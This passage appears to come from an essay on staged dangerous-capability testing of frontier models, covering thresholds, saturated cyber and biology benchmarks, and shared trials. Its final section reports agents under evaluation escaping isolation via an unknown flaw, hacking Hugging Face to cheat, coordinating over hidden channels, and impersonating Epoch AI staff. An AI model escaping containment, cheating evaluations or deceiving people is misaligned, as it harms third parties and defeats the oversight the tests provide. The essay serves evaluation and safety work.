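| Anthropic, in the report on Claude 4 | The same kind of plan | Not given | Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 (not significant); Sonnet 4: 1.7 (not significant); Opus 4: 2.5 |
| Anthropic, in the report on Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstructing a virus | Not given | Sonnet 3.7: 1.32; Opus 4: 1.82; Opus 4.5: 1.97 |
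| Meta | Cybersecurity challenge | 62 | No figure (not significant) |

Anthropic's later trials come close to an audit because they include weaker models alongside the strongest one. The uplift ratios rise with each generation, which is some evidence that general ability and uplift go together. Results from follow-up tests can also vary between trials. Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in Anthropic's first report but only 1.5 in the next trial of the same kind, so a trigger set at 1.8 would have flagged it in the first trial but not the next. Most of these trials also measured written work rather than laboratory work.

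OpenAI ran deeper, worst-case tests on gpt-oss even though the model had stayed below the company's indicative thresholds. The results agreed with those of the ordinary tests, so the initial screening appears to have been right for this model. AI companies also paid for part of the Active Site trial through the Frontier Model Forum, one of the trial's two funders.

None of these developers tested a random sample of the models that a screen had cleared, so their results don't give a miss rate. A single company would struggle to produce one, since it may release only a few distinct models a year. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government institutes keep secure registries of evaluation results and combine data from different developers. An institute could then choose a few cleared models from across the industry each year, run the harder tests on them, and publish the number of misses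 without naming the companies.

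## What happens when every new model sets off the first stage?

Staging saves money only if a fair number of models stay below the trigger threshold. As late as April 2025, OpenAI judged its new o3 and o4-mini models below its High threshold in all three areas it tracks. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved 16 of the firm's 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Over the next year and a half, developers found it much harder to show that their best models were below the threshold.

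| Date | Model | Area | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattack | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattack | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattack | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
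| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | Critical |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Chemistry and biology | Past one threshold, short of the next |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Cyberattack and biology | Google can't rule out that it is approaching the critical levels |

Google kept testing its two flagged models until it reached a conclusion, while OpenAI twice acted without one. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, reports that the model performed well above human experts on biology tests but below a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks. xAI added safeguards.

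Once a company accepts that its models are past a threshold, a screen for that threshold no longer affects any decision. Anthropic already accepts that Opus 5.5 is past its first chemical and biological threshold, so it needs a test that can measure how far the model is from the second.

### Gemini and the cyber alarm

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google looked more closely and concluded that the model was below the critical level.

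Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how this worked for the next generation. The screen was a set of 50 hacking challenges, each testing one skill that an attacker could be held back by lacking. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two cases it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted both after reading the records and deciding that it could probably have succeeded in the intended way.

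Google's follow-up test had 13 newer challenges, each a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish any of them. Google's security experts judged the model to be below the critical level, though Google described these results as preliminary.

A score of zero out of 13 is more reassuring when testers have made more attempts at each challenge. Google makes between 10 and 200, and counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. After 200 failures in a row, testers can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on that challenge is below 1.5%. After ten failures, it could still be as high as 26%. A score for complete attacks also doesn't show whether a model failed at the first stage or the last.

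The same thing happened in February 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the new model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and reached the alert threshold, but extra tests put it below the critical level. Google also tested it in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more computation for reasoning. This didn't make it better at hacking, and it did considerably worse for the money spent.

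By October, Google could no longer give a clear answer. In the summary that thezvi quotes, Google says it can't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information.

An alert threshold is supposed to go off before a model has the critical capability. The earlier alarms were false in the sense that those models lacked it, but they gave Google more than a year's warning. The threshold could give that warning only once. After Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could no longer count on its safety buffer to keep the next models below the critical level, so every later release needed its own evidence from harder tests.

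In biology, the alarm went off and then stopped. Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, and further analysis then showed that it hadn't. Google revised its framework, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold even though it did significantly better on LAB-Bench. (Its score on the virology troubleshooting test didn't change significantly.)

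Google says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may well be. Expert red teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved attackers time. Still, Google had changed its rules after an alarm, and a model with better biology scores then didn't set one off. Eleven months later, Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level.

AI research is the main exception to the pattern of repeated alarms, but the screen there has weakened too. Google uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a score of 1 matches a solution written by a human. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, and both stayed below the alert threshold. Google argued that a model with a low score on such a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress much, but that argument doesn't apply to models that average above the human solution.

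For Argon, Google also looked at its own research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

### What an always-on alarm can still measure

If a screen flags every model, the company has to run both the screen and the follow-up test each time. In the worked example, that would cost 51 units per model, compared with 50 for the follow-up test alone. The extra unit hardly matters, but the company no longer saves anything by screening, and it has to find experts and time for follow-up tests on every release.

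A screen that every new model triggers can still rank models. Suppose a company's three successive models score 50%, 65% and 80% on a screen with a trigger of 40%. All three get the follow-up test, but the company can still see from the scores how fast its models are improving.

A saturated screen can't measure much further improvement. Gemini 3 Pro left only one of the 12 hard challenges unsolved, so its successors can solve at most one more. Google's scoring rule makes saturation come sooner, because it counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. In 200 attempts, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so, and it then gets the same credit as a model that succeeds every time. The rule makes sense for a screen, because an attacker may need only one success. But Google could also report success rates, which would let it compare models on the old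 challenges for longer.

### Building harder tests

Google started work on its 13 complete attacks because it expected the older challenges to become too easy. Others are also building new tests. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Irregular released a new benchmark for offensive hacking in late June 2026, and that the security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI have been developing their own. It also quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

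Results on Zero Energy, UK AISI's newest cyber range, show how quickly this can happen. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with modern protections and no attack path planted by the designers. UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

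The range distinguished Sol from Astra very clearly, but it would have been useless as an early warning because scores went from zero to complete success with nothing in between. A developer that used it as its only screen would have cleared Sol and then found that the next model was far past any sensible trigger. A range like this works better as the hardest in a series of increasingly difficult tests.

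Testers also can't distinguish the two Astra models by their success rates on Zero Energy, but the models differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Attackers care about both time and cost, so testers can still learn something from a range that every new model completes.

A high score on a harder test still takes judgement to interpret. Zero Energy was easier than UK AISI intended because a configuration error let the models bypass the outer machines. It ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

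Making the first stage too hard is also risky. If Google had screened Gemini 3 Pro only with complete attacks, the model would have scored zero, and nobody would have noticed that it had nearly doubled its score on the single-skill challenges. A human attacker who needed help with only one of those skills might have found the model very useful. UK AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, either.

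### Running the follow-up tests every time

Google ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because its predecessor had reached the alert threshold. This is a sensible default. Once one model reaches the threshold, a company can move its successors straight to the harder tests unless it has good reason to think they are weaker.

In cybersecurity, running the harder test on every model is cheap. Ten runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to $1,680, and each would take less than a day. The first stage could not cause the company to miss a dangerous model, and the company could count how many the first stage would have missed.

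Some human studies can become routine too. For the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google recruited 610 people online to measure how much its models could change people's beliefs and behaviour. But studies based on conversations are much easier to organise than those that need weeks of laboratory work.

Even when companies routinely run the harder tests on new models, they still need a way to decide whether a minor version needs them too. Google ran its full set of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran a few on the final version to see whether it had changed enough to justify repeating the full set. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on those few tests to catch any improvement since the earlier version.

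Routine tests can become a formality, and outsiders need details to tell whether they have. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complained that Google gave only a quick summary of its results. Google's safety report on Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi still found some scores impossible to interpret. He thinks companies across the industry increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, and that this works only at companies with a strong safety culture.

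### Applying safeguards before the answer is in

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it turned on safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The case for doing this is strong when models are improving quickly, because a long trial might end after the next model is out, and a company that builds safeguards too early will probably need them soon.

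If the High cybersecurity label was premature for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it was premature by a few months at most. OpenAI assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High before Astra, and Astra became Critical only seven months after Codex.

Much of the burden of precaution falls on people who mean no harm. A model may refuse a virologist's ordinary questions, and a small company may have to wait for a tool that would help it find its own security flaws. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave Argon only to trusted security teams in its Fairwind programme, with paying customers next. This gives a head start only to the defenders Google has chosen.

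If a company never finishes the harder tests, it can't even identify the first stage's false alarms, so it can't tell whether the first stage's warnings are related to danger.

A company that treats its model as High as a precaution still has to find out whether it reaches the Critical threshold. It also has to test whether users can get around the safeguards it relies on. Most of those safeguards don't work at all for a model whose weights anyone can download.

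Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think looks like the best version of this approach. Google protected users with safeguards while it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level. When it finished the analysis, it found that the warning had come before the model reached that level, but it still kept safeguards for biology.

### Testing the whole field at intervals

Companies could share one large trial for the most expensive tests. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial in which novices used several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial.

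If companies pooled their money, they could run trials big enough to give a clear answer. A trial with two groups of 430 people would cost about $11 million at the same cost per person as the $1.9 million Active Site trial, and probably less because many of the costs are fixed. Six companies splitting the bill would each pay under $2 million.

Periodic trials produce results late, which matters most when they find no risk. If an older model gives novices substantial help, companies can reasonably assume that stronger models will too, and skip testing them for it. But a finding that the older model gives no help is little evidence about a model released a year later. Periodic trials are therefore much better for justifying safeguards than for clearing new models.

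Trials that include weaker models are also useful for fixing the first-stage tests. If a trial showed that scores on a benchmark had little to do with how much a model helps people in the laboratory, companies could drop that benchmark, even if every current model sets it off.

### When the test itself does damage

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to CSIS, the models being tested found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

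According to CSIS's timeline, there were warning signs for weeks before the break-in. Models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. OpenAI noticed only after this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

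In a second case, in October, the outside testing company Trajectory Labs told agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. Geekweek's Polish report *Niewinny asystent?* describes how about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and set up a decoy, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. Some agents pretended to be Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon with its standard safeguards on, but Epoch hasn't confirmed which model they used.

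Gating can prevent accidents like these by reducing the number of dangerous tests, but the tests it removes are the ones least likely to go wrong. Weak models skip the simulated attack when a quiz would do, while the most capable models, which are the most likely to escape, still go through it. If every new model sets off the screen, the gate doesn't prevent any simulated attacks.

A gate also would not have helped with the early trouble at OpenAI, which began in training, or with the Trajectory Labs test, which involved mathematics answers rather than hacking. Agents with internet access can do damage during screening, so better containment has to come first and cover the early stages too.

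A screen can still help if testers use it to decide how to run the next test, as well as whether to run it. If a model does well on short hacking tasks, testers could put it in an environment with no outside connection, monitor it live, and have someone ready to shut it down. They should also check that each task has a solution, since the agents in both episodes had been given impossible tasks.

Containment can make a test less accurate. Google lets its agents search the web during hacking challenges, as an attacker would, and a model without this access might score too low. Testers can partly replace it with a saved copy of useful web pages, though the copy won't include everything an attacker could look up. For the most capable models, a somewhat less realistic test is probably worth accepting if the company leaves a wider safety buffer.

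Weak containment can also leave a developer without the test altogether. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, including any unrelated to the incident. CSIS wants Congress to pay for secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities, where outside evaluators could work more safely than in environments they had to build themselves.
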